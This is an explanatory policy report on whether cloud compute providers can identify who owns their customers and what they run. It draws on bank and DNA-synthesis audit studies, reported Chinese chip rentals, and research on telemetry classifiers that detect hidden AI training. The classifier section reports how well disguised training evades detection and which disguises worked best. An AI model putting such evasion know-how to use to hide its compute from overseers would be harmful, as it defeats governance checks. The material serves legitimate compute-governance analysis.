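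ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes a study in which researchers emailed about 5,000 banks on behalf of 12 shell companies. They registered some of the companies in Australia and New Zealand, as a low-risk comparison, and others in tax havens or in countries associated with corruption or terrorism. They also varied the revenue mentioned in the emails, from $500,000 to $30 million.

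The amount of money made no significant difference to the replies. The evidence on risk is less clear. ICIJ, reporting on an early draft, said different risk profiles made "almost no difference". In the later abstract, in *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman call banks "moderately responsive" to risk but say the effects were small. The later wording is probably more reliable.

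Banks were somewhat more likely to refuse or ignore the companies with the strongest signs of terrorism risk or secrecy, but they did not check them more thoroughly. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not say that the documents had to be the owner's. A bank that sent such a reply might accept the passport of Tamarind's Irish director. A compute provider that copied the bank's procedure could collect every document it required from Tamarind without learning that its parent is in Shenzhen.

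Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) report in *Behavioral Institutionalism* that only 22.7% of the emails got an answer. Most of the banks that didn't reply probably just don't answer such emails, since about three-quarters had also ignored a harmless enquiry before the experiment. Some may have been screening quietly by not replying.

Findley and colleagues suggest that banks follow routines. An employee with a checklist asks every company for the same documents and may never consider how risky or profitable a particular customer is. This would explain the banks' weak response to both risk and money, though the experiment did not test it directly. In the simple model of a compute provider, by contrast, the provider compares the margin on a customer with the cost of checking.

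Routines probably matter most for self-serve compute accounts, where every customer answers the same questions on a web form. If the form has no question about the ultimate parent company, giving the provider more to gain or lose won't change what it learns until someone rewrites the form. Large chip contracts are different because salespeople and lawyers handle them individually. A bank also can't tell much about what it will earn from a company from the revenue the company mentions in an email, whereas a salesperson negotiating a contract with a $100,000 commission knows that a refusal would cost them that amount.

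### Selling synthetic DNA

DNA makers resemble compute providers more than banks do, because they sell a technical product, mostly to organisations, and a small number of their customers could do great harm with it. *Screening State of Play*, which draws on 18 interviews with DNA makers and others involved in the trade, reports that makers typically verify a buyer's identity, check that the buyer belongs to a trusted organisation with a legitimate use for the DNA, and follow up anything suspicious.

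Researchers at MIT tested DNA providers' practices as of October 2023, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) reports that 36 of 38 providers shipped DNA fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The 36 included 12 of the 13 tested members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body whose members screen orders voluntarily. The buyer was an organisation that does no laboratory work, which should have prompted questions about why it wanted the material.

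*Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, the researchers' own account, reports that only one of the 36 asked for evidence that the buyer was authorised. Several members of the consortium told the researchers that they had noticed material of concern but shipped it because the sale was legal. Several providers said that they could not ask for authorisation without losing customers to less cautious companies.

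This is the most direct evidence from these trades that sellers expect to lose honest customers by checking, although a company that has just failed a test has a reason to blame its competitors. The law also gives sellers little reason to accept that loss. In most countries, providers mainly risk penalties under export control law, for sending dangerous material abroad without a licence, according to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*.

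The DNA test did not compare different kinds of buyer, so it can't show what would have made providers more careful. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes the consortium's plan for a test in 2024 and 2025 that would vary both the customers and the risk of their orders.

Checks are harder for compute providers than for DNA makers in one respect, because a DNA maker knows exactly what it is being asked to make, while a compute provider may not know what its customer will run. But a poor check at sign-up does less damage in compute rental if the provider keeps watching the account, whereas a DNA maker can't take its product back after delivery.

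### What a test of compute providers could measure

None of these experiments included a compute provider, so they don't directly measure how often providers ask who owns their customers. Researchers could test this fairly easily for self-serve accounts. They could apply in the name of real companies with different owners, as they did with the banks, and record whether each provider asked about the ultimate parent and wanted proof.

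A test of large contracts would be much harder to justify. Findley and colleagues defended their deception partly on the grounds that each reply took a formation firm only three to five minutes. A fake negotiation for 500 chips could occupy lawyers and engineers for weeks, and the provider might reserve capacity that a real customer needed. Researchers who stopped after the first email would miss checks the provider makes later, before signing.

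There may also be too few providers to measure small effects. A test would need about 1,000 approaches for each version of the email to reliably detect a change as small as the one that followed the offer of extra money to formation firms. With 100 approaches per version, it could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. Researchers could still learn a lot by counting how many providers ask about ownership at all, as the DNA test did with only 38 companies.

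## Who has been renting AI compute, and what did the providers know?

Reporters have uncovered most of the known cases in which Chinese organisations rented advanced AI chips. In the largest cases, the provider almost certainly knew who its customer was, but before November 2026 it usually had no legal reason to refuse. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, calls such rentals "perfectly legal", even when the chips were in the United States.

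### The known rentals

| Customer | Provider | Reported size | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | Amazon Web Services, through an intermediary | About $28,000 of computing time | Reuters, from Chinese procurement papers |
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | A data centre in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | The Wall Street Journal |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200 chips for $1.2 billion | The Financial Times |
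| ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | Oracle and others, in the US and Southeast Asia | Not disclosed | The Information and The Wall Street Journal |
| Alibaba, through a Singapore subsidiary | Megaspeed and others, in Southeast Asia | Entries for 1,055 computing systems in one month | Reuters, from Megaspeed's internal records |

Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had paid 200,000 yuan for an Amazon account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. At $4.50 per chip-hour, the price Nebius charges today, that would rent only one eight-chip server for about a month. The university bought through an intermediary, Yunda Technology, so Amazon may have had only the intermediary's name on file. But the university had described the purchase in a public tender document, which anyone searching Chinese procurement notices could have found. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations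 have sought restricted US technology through cloud services, according to Tan.

INF Tech used its chips in Indonesia to train AI systems for finance and science. A B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, so INF Tech's cluster was equivalent to roughly 5,800 H100s and Tencent's to about 37,500. Tan considers INF Tech's cluster large enough to adapt a frontier model but far too small to train a new one.

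The Japanese provider did not need a customer check to learn that Tencent is based in China. Tencent is one of the best-known companies there, and no provider signs a $1.2 billion contract without finding out who will pay. The same is true of many data centre operators in Southeast Asia, where Tan says Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity under contracts of five to seven years.

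ByteDance also rented compute inside the United States. TweakTown's *Loophole* cites a report by The Information that the company was using Nvidia's best chips through Oracle and that China Telecom had made similar arrangements with other providers. Selling the chips to Oracle for use in the US was not an export, and renting them out was a service, so neither step needed a licence.

### Megaspeed

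Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud, is harder to classify, because US authorities suspect that some of its chips went to China. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. That left very little time to find out who owned the company and who its customers would be. Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*.

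Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which add up to $13.3 billion. That total overstates the size of the business because it includes loans, deposits, amendments and overlapping transactions, and Reuters could not establish which deals went through (The Straits Times, *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals*, 2026).

Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, appears repeatedly in the records as a customer. Two entries from March 2025 list refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440, or about $3.45 million per system in each case. A few months later, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, agreed to pay its own supplier about $3.2 million for each Nvidia GB300 module, before extra components. Apex's deposits may therefore have covered roughly the full price of the machines it planned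 to use. If each system is a rack of 72 chips, as the price suggests, the two entries cover about 76,000 chips.

So Megaspeed knew it was dealing with Alibaba. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that the records do not identify the end users, show whether Chinese companies logged in remotely, or show hardware reaching China. The size of the deposits also raises a legal question, because a tenant that pays for the hardware in advance looks much like a buyer, and US rules from 2023 were meant to curb shipments of restricted chips acquired on behalf of Chinese companies.

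Nvidia had warnings about Megaspeed well before it stopped selling to the company. A US official visited one of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres in September 2024, according to New York Times reporting retold in the Arabic-language article *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. Officials were worried because some Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes and someone could easily ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They passed their concerns on to Nvidia.

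In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, according to a statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). When the Times published its findings that October, Nvidia still said there was no evidence that anyone was smuggling its chips to China.

The "no sell" list may not have stopped Megaspeed from buying chips. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the company kept buying them, and asks whether the ban covered its subsidiaries. His criticism appears in *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) on RedState, a partisan conservative site, but Megaspeed's own records give it some support. They show that Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 modules for $804 million in July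 2025, a month after Nvidia's ban.

The seller was Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US blacklisted in 2023. Reuters could not confirm that Aivres delivered the modules. Nvidia now says it is completing its checks on Aivres and does not plan to sell to Aivres. Banning one company by name does little if its subsidiary can order from a server maker instead.

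On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on BIS's Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by the EAR, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that diversion happened. A criminal investigation continues, and the departments' November statement announced no charges against Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba disputes Apex's listing.

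Press reports said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, and that she had helped arrange smuggling deals. Reuters could not verify the reports or her alleged links to the Chinese government, and China has denied the accusations. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Nvidia has started an independent investigation and set up an export control committee, and House Democrats are investigating whether the company influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

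### Smuggled chips and stolen computing time

Smuggling, unlike rental, puts the chips themselves in China, and the 2026 discoveries in Shanghai show how hard they are to trace afterwards. Bloomberg found loan papers in which a Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered a GB300 rack as collateral. Reporters looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had made it. Gigabyte would not say who had bought it. Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the rack to China.

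Checking a customer's identity at the time of sale might not have prevented this, because racks often pass through several companies before anyone installs them. Physical inspections are more useful against smuggling, but inspectors can't tell who logs in to chips that have not been moved.

Criminals also rent servers under false names. In 2021 Charles Parks, from Nebraska, opened accounts with two large cloud providers using several names and companies, including MultiMillionaire LLC. According to federal prosecutors in Brooklyn, he persuaded the providers to give him more computing power and let him pay later. He mined nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency and left $3.5 million of bills unpaid. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024.

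The providers bore the loss in this case, so they had a strong financial reason to check. They noticed the unusual usage and unpaid bills and asked Parks about them, but he put them off. Sellers with less to lose would presumably be easier to put off.

### How much compute do Chinese companies rent?

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026, first published by The Substrate) gives a range of about 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. This unit expresses each chip's peak speed as a multiple of an H100's.

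The range is wide because its two ends measure different things. For the upper end, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that US chip designers sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves about 16 million, and subtracting the chips used by the leading US AI developers leaves 11 million. King then sorts through buyers that are harder to identify and arrives at about 9 million. This is all the capacity available to rent worldwide, so Chinese companies would be using all of it only if nobody else rented any.

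The lower figure counts only rentals that journalists have reported, so it excludes any they have not found. King thinks the true number is probably close to the lower figure, if the reports are accurate. INF Tech and Tencent together account for only about 43,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% of the lower figure, so nearly all of it must come from other arrangements.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to allow for undiscovered rentals. It assigns a range of possible sizes to each known or suspected cluster, then runs 200,000 simulations, each of which draws one size from every range and adds them up. The median total is about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The most important uncertainty is the size of a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance.

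The calculation also multiplies the total to allow for unreported clusters, and no data can settle how large this multiplier should be. If the known clusters added up to 700,000, for example, a multiplier of 1.2 would give 840,000 and a multiplier of 2 would give 1.4 million. Running the simulation more times would not reduce this uncertainty.

King and ChinaTalk get similar numbers, but this is only mildly reassuring because both rely on press reports about many of the same data centres. A companion ChinaTalk article instead estimates how much computing China's AI services and training runs need. Its estimate for all of China's compute is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which matches the first article's total, which includes chips in China.

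But that result depends heavily on the assumption that 20% of the chips are working at any moment. At 30% the total falls to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, and at 10% it rises to 5.6 million. About 1.8 million of these are inside China, according to the first article. Subtracting them leaves between almost zero and about 3.8 million H100-equivalents of rented compute, so the agreement between the two totals is weak evidence of how much compute is rented.

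Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This estimate is easy to confuse with King's lower figure for rentals because the numbers are almost the same, but they count different chips.

Sources also disagree somewhat about how useful the rented chips are. ChinaTalk argues that delays over long distances probably prevent Chinese companies from using them for large training runs. Such delays would be a problem for a company combining clusters in several countries. They should matter much less within one large cluster, where the chips exchange data with each other and the customer in China mainly sends instructions and collects results. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

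Providers could narrow the range considerably by totaling their own billing records. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. King is not aware of any provider that gives that figure to the US government.

### What providers check without being told to

In their standard terms, cloud companies mostly ask customers to make promises. In 2025, Amazon Web Services' customer agreement required customers to obey export and sanctions laws and to declare that neither they nor anyone who owned or controlled them was on a list of restricted parties. Tamarind, the invented start-up with a parent in Shenzhen, could have signed this truthfully, since none of its owners is on a list. The agreement also made customers responsible for how they used the service, which helps Amazon in a dispute but does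 not show who a customer's owners are.

An Amazon customer must also give a payment card and confirm a phone number to open an account. These steps help against people like Parks, although he got past two providers' checks. They do not reveal a corporate customer's ultimate parent.

Providers could learn more by monitoring customers' workloads. Tan says they are technically able to, but cloud companies generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy. They do see how many chips a customer uses, and a sudden order for thousands could prompt a call from a salesperson. Providers publish little about these calls, so their terms may understate how carefully they check large customers.

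Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, published in May 2023, borrowed the idea of KYC from banking. It proposed that operators of powerful AI should know the cloud their systems run on, the customers who use them and the content they generate. A legal duty of this kind would bind Microsoft's competitors too, and Microsoft already had the lawyers and compliance staff to meet it. Microsoft is presumably one of the four companies that would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese customers.

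### Nvidia's limit on Chinese renters

In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), the limit applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on by word of mouth. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. CNBC later reported much the same policy, under which Nvidia would not sell chips to companies that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese firms.

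A provider can obey this limit and still serve very large Chinese customers. For example, a provider with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to Alibaba, even though one with 1,000 chips could not rent 600 to a Chinese university. The limit does give providers a reason, which few had before, to find out which of their customers are Chinese. But Nvidia would have to rely on the providers' figures unless it audited them, and a provider that sells through resellers may not know whether the end users are Chinese.

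Nvidia has not said publicly why it acted, but its warnings to buyers are the best clue. According to UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing*, which retells CNBC's report, Nvidia had been warning buyers for months about the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the US government control cloud access in the same way as physical exports. Nvidia told them the bill could expose both them and Nvidia to legal action in the United States. The House of Representatives had passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not.

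Political pressure was growing at the same time. In July the US government had accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of using Nvidia chips through data centres in East Asia, and the investigation of Megaspeed was in its third year. The press reports about Jensen Huang are probably a weaker explanation for the limit, because most appeared after the Financial Times had revealed it.

Events after the BIS remote access rule took effect on 19 November also suggest that legal risk matters most. Within a week, Nvidia sellers were telling neoclouds that they would get no chips if they rented any of the capacity to Chinese firms, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. Nvidia also told server makers to temporarily stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report retold by Leon, in *Nvidia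 Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*. Before the rule, when Nvidia was warning buyers about a bill that the Senate had not passed, it let cloud companies keep their existing Chinese contracts and rent almost half of their new capacity to Chinese customers. The government blacklisted Megaspeed in the same week, so the change may not be due to the rule alone.

Refusing these buyers has a financial cost. Sellers are looking for new customers for thousands of B300 chips, many meant for data centres serving Chinese firms, and B300 rental prices have fallen by about 7% in a month. The drop is small compared with the steep rises earlier in the year, and Asian data centres are already approaching American customers.

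The sellers' ban is stricter than the rule that prompted it. A neocloud could still legally rent Tamarind its 500 H100s, because the rule requires a licence only for larger quantities. But a neocloud that had accepted the sellers' terms would have to refuse, provided it had traced Tamarind's shares back to Shenzhen.

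## What can a provider find out about a customer and its workload?

A law can sensibly require a provider to know only what it can find out. Providers know quite precisely how much computing power a customer has rented. They can often tell whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one, at least if the customer isn't trying to hide it. But they can't learn who owns the customer from their machines.

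### What the provider already holds

Lennart Heim and his co-authors examined this in *Governing Through the Cloud*, drawing on providers' privacy policies and on interviews. They sort the information into five kinds:

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Could a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
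| Billing records | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster readings | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, usually at a cost in speed |
| Machine readings | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | To some extent, usually at a cost in speed |
| Content | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

A provider's information is most reliable about the machines and least reliable about the customer. This is a problem for export control, which depends mainly on who the customer's ultimate parent is.

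Providers collect the machine data for purposes such as billing and finding faults. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, providers large and small told Heim and his co-authors that they often use this data to understand customers' workloads and improve their service. When cloud companies say they don't monitor workloads, they may mean only that they don't use the data to police customers.

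What a provider can see also depends on the type of rental. A provider often runs its own software, called a hypervisor, underneath the customer's system and can take readings from there. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer is responsible for all the software on the machine, but the provider still controls the network. A reseller that owns no hardware may see only the bill.

### From chip-hours to operations

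Egan and Heim wanted to define their threshold by the total number of operations because providers already bill by the chip-hour, which converts easily:

operations = number of chips × useful operations per second × seconds

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so a reasonable figure for an H100 in a large training run is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. A customer with 1,000 H100s could therefore perform

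1,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

At Nebius's price of $4.50 per chip-hour, this would cost about $9.7 million. The computation would still be only about 1/32 of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report a training run. Reaching that threshold in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s and $310 million. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates around 60,000 chips, which seems too high, since about 38,000 would be enough even at the 34% utilisation it assumes.

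Tamarind, the invented start-up with 500 H100s for a year, could theoretically perform at most 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, but would do about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations of useful work at this rate. If the law set a threshold at 10²⁵, Tamarind would be above it on the first measure and below it on the second. A rule would have to specify which measure to use and which operations count, because an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. The remote access rule avoids the problem by adding up the chips' TPP, which doesn't depend on how long or how heavily they are used.

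A provider can improve its estimate by measuring what the chips do. AI chips contain counters that record, for example, how many instructions the chip has executed. Power use is a rougher guide, since it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

Even a perfectly accurate total of a customer's compute wouldn't show how the customer used it. Tamarind could have trained one large model, trained forty small ones or spent the year answering users' questions. The total only sets an upper limit on the size of any single job.

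### Training or inference?

Running a finished model, called inference, leaves different traces from training. Inference passes data through the model once, in the forward direction. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and then updates the model's parameters. In a large training run, thousands of chips also exchange data in regular patterns for weeks, with little traffic to the internet.

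The difference between training and inference shows in a building's electricity use. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training typically runs thousands of chips at or near full power for several days to several months. When many of the chips go idle together, power can drop to 20–25% of the full level within seconds and recover just as fast. Power demand from inference varies more randomly.

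When Heim and his co-authors wrote in 2024, the best evidence that software could classify workloads came from a public set of more than 3,000 jobs run at MIT. Classifiers trained on it could tell apart ten designs of AI workload with 95% accuracy. Heim and his co-authors thought real customers' workloads might be harder to classify, because researchers had run most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on only a few types of hardware. They also warned that a 5% error rate could be too high if a provider had to report its findings to a regulator.

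Newer tests have done better. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 162 workloads on nine kinds of chip. They used nine basic readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Their classifier correctly judged whether a chip was training a model 98.2% of the time, missing about 1% of training jobs and wrongly flagging about 3% of other workloads.

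Rahman and Tajdari then tried to disguise training as something else. The classifier's average accuracy on disguises that were new to it was 92 to 95%, depending on whether the average included disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier. Its accuracy on the hardest disguises was only 43 to 87%. A provider could therefore use this method to notice when an honest customer changes plans, but shouldn't rely on it to confirm that a determined customer isn't hiding training.

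*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured power from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the supply cables of a single H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. Using five seconds of recording, a classifier could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Parameter updates were the clearest sign of training.

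Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training, each against a classifier that had seen only the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised detection under the fourth to 98% or more, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so it might do worse against a new one. All the disguises slowed training, by 28 to 69%. At those speeds, the same training would cost a customer 1.4 to 3.3 times as much in rent, which is probably a better deterrent for a start-up than for a government.

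Both tests were far smaller than a frontier training run. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight at once. Larger runs may be easier to recognise, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6% of the jobs that used several chips. But providers would have to check this on their own clusters, and again whenever they installed a new type of chip.

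It also matters who controls the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a customer controls its own programs but not the system underneath, whereas a customer renting bare metal controls both. An outside probe doesn't depend on that assumption, and the company that owns the machines could install one fairly easily. An outside inspector would need physical access, probably continuously.

Tamarind's landlord has even less information, because a single meter may cover a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this case as one dominant training run on top of many smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. The smaller jobs have faint rhythms similar to the main run's, which makes the main run harder to pick out.

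The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that models increasingly benefit from extra computation during use, and that the two may come to look alike. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the model produces many answers, which is inference, and then learns from the ones that score well.

Heim and his co-authors suggest combining these methods with asking any customer that has enough chips for a frontier model what it plans to do. The provider would then run a classifier to see whether the machines' behaviour fits the answer, and follow up if it doesn't. This could catch a customer that claims to be running a chatbot while it trains a new model. It wouldn't catch Tamarind, which truthfully says it is training a model, because these tests weren't designed to distinguish a model that recognises speech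 from one that guides missiles.

### Capable models that fall below the line

Most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). Many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. These figures are evidence against the assumption behind thresholds based on size, which is that the most dangerous models take the most computing power to train.

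Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said some of these models advanced the frontier of what AI can do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. So a duty that applied only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the year's releases from a leading developer. It might catch a larger share of other companies' models, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, but outsiders can't check this because those rivals mostly keep their figures secret.

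The main reason is better methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, writes that improved algorithms have massively reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If, for illustration, the requirement fell by a factor of three each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in late 2023, enough to meet the legal threshold, would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in late 2026. That is a factor of 27 below the same threshold, and 1,200 H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days.

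Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between size and capability. Kaplan compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on an index of capabilities (137 against 149). A limit based on loss would therefore have applied to the weaker model first. A count of operations does include those used for reinforcement learning, as long as the customer runs it on the chips of the provider doing the counting.

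One response is to lower the threshold. McCandlish says that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models from large developers. He also says that relying on 10²⁶ alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. A customer could reach 10²⁵ in 90 days with about 3,200 H100s, for roughly $31 million. Few customers spend that much, so thorough checks on all of them would still be affordable. But if methods keep improving, the threshold will have to keep falling, and each cut will cover more customers with ordinary purposes.

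Another response is to count all the compute a customer rents instead of counting each model separately. A leading developer also needs chips to try out ideas and serve its users, so its total is large even when no single training run is. Providers can easily get this total from their billing records, without working out which chip-hours went into which model. Counting this way would do little to identify a small group that rents only enough to train one capable model.

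McCandlish wants rules to consider a model's capabilities as well as its size. A provider can't measure capabilities without access to the model, so it would have to get that information from the developer or from someone who tests the model.

### Who is behind the account?

A provider relies mostly on documents to learn who owns a customer. Its technical records contain a few hints, such as the internet addresses and time zones from which people log in. If Tamarind's engineers log in from Shenzhen, the provider has a good reason to ask about Tamarind's owners. But an Irish company with Irish owners could employ engineers in Shenzhen, and customers can falsify many of these details.

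Heim and his co-authors nevertheless think providers can verify the identity of the largest customers, because there are so few of them. A bank may commission an intelligence report on its riskiest corporate customers and their owners, and a provider could do the same. A $20,000 report would add less than 0.2% to the bill for Tamarind's $11.6 million contract.

Layers of ownership make such an investigation less certain. Tamarind, its holding company and the parent are registered in three different places, and the provider needs reliable records from each. If it had an 80% chance of getting them in each place, independently of the others, it would have about a 51% chance of documenting the whole chain. A lender or a dominant customer can sometimes direct a company without owning any of it, so shareholdings don't always show who is in control. The owners can also change soon after the provider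 finishes its check.

Customers may also submit forged papers. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that websites were already claiming in 2024 to produce convincing photographs of fake identity documents with AI. The same methods might work for company papers. A provider can guard against this by getting a document directly from the register that issued it, though some registers do not verify what companies tell them.

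A reseller makes even the numbers harder to interpret. If a reseller rents 5,000 H100s from a neocloud and divides them among ten customers like Tamarind, the neocloud sees one account that could perform up to 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations a year. That is enough to cross the old reporting line, although no single customer could come near it. The neocloud can partly correct for this by checking which chips exchange a lot of data over its network, since those chips are probably working on the same job. It might find ten groups of 500 chips, but it would still need the reseller to say who was using each one.

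A provider can fairly easily add up a customer's use across its own data centres, but it can underestimate the total because it doesn't see the customer's use of other providers. Sharing customer data between providers could reveal commercial secrets or break competition law. Egan and Heim recommended that the US government publish guidance on what providers may tell each other.

Seferis and Fist (2025), cited by Rahman and Tajdari, argue that providers can detect a training run split across several of them if each can recognise the training on its own chips. But the providers also need to know that the parts belong to the same run. If one provider has a contract with a company and another has a contract with its sister company under a different name, they can't add up the compute used by the two until someone has traced both companies to the same parent.

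Heim and his co-authors expected the splitting of training runs among providers to be a limited problem at the frontier. Each new generation of models needed about ten times as much computing power as the last, so a threshold just above existing models would force a customer to split training of the next one among more than ten large providers. Few customers could do that unnoticed. Kaplan's figures weaken this argument, because a developer that can build a leading model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations does not need to split its training.

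### Work the provider cannot look into

Customers can encrypt their data in storage and while it travels over a network, but a machine ordinarily has to decrypt the data to process it. A provider that controls the machine could then read it. Providers' terms generally forbid this unless the customer agrees, the law requires it, or the provider needs to do it to keep the system running.

Confidential computing replaces that promise with a technical barrier, a protected part of the hardware called a trusted execution environment. Nvidia's H100 and some AMD and Intel server processors have one. Honest customers have good reason to want this protection, because a trained model may be the most valuable thing they own.

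Confidential computing hides little of the information a provider would use for checks. The provider can still count the chips and hours, measure the power supplied and see how much data moves between machines, although it may lose some readings taken on the chip itself. Identity checks don't depend on reading the customer's content.

But very detailed measurements can undermine the customer's privacy. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and parameters of AI models, and even users' text. A provider that recorded power millions of times a second might be collecting data that reveals its customers' trade secrets. Readings taken once a second are probably much less risky, and according to Rahman and Tajdari's results, they are nearly as good for recognising ordinary training.

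The same protected hardware can also help a customer prove something about its work by producing a signed statement, called an attestation, about the software it is running. The customer decides what to disclose and to whom. Tamarind might prove to the neocloud that it had used a particular set of speech recordings without handing them over. As of 2024, developers had not fully tested such methods in commercial use, and one proposed way of verifying training data still required the customer to show sensitive data to the verifier.

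Proving that something did not happen is harder. To show that it never trained a second, undeclared model, Tamarind would have to account for all 4.4 million chip-hours in its contract. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposed hardware that could support such claims by tracking all the computation, but the design is at an early stage.

The neocloud could make some statements about Tamarind today without reading any of its files:

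| Statement | Could the neocloud vouch for it? |
|---|---|
| Tamarind's reseller rented 500 H100s for a year | Yes, from its billing records |
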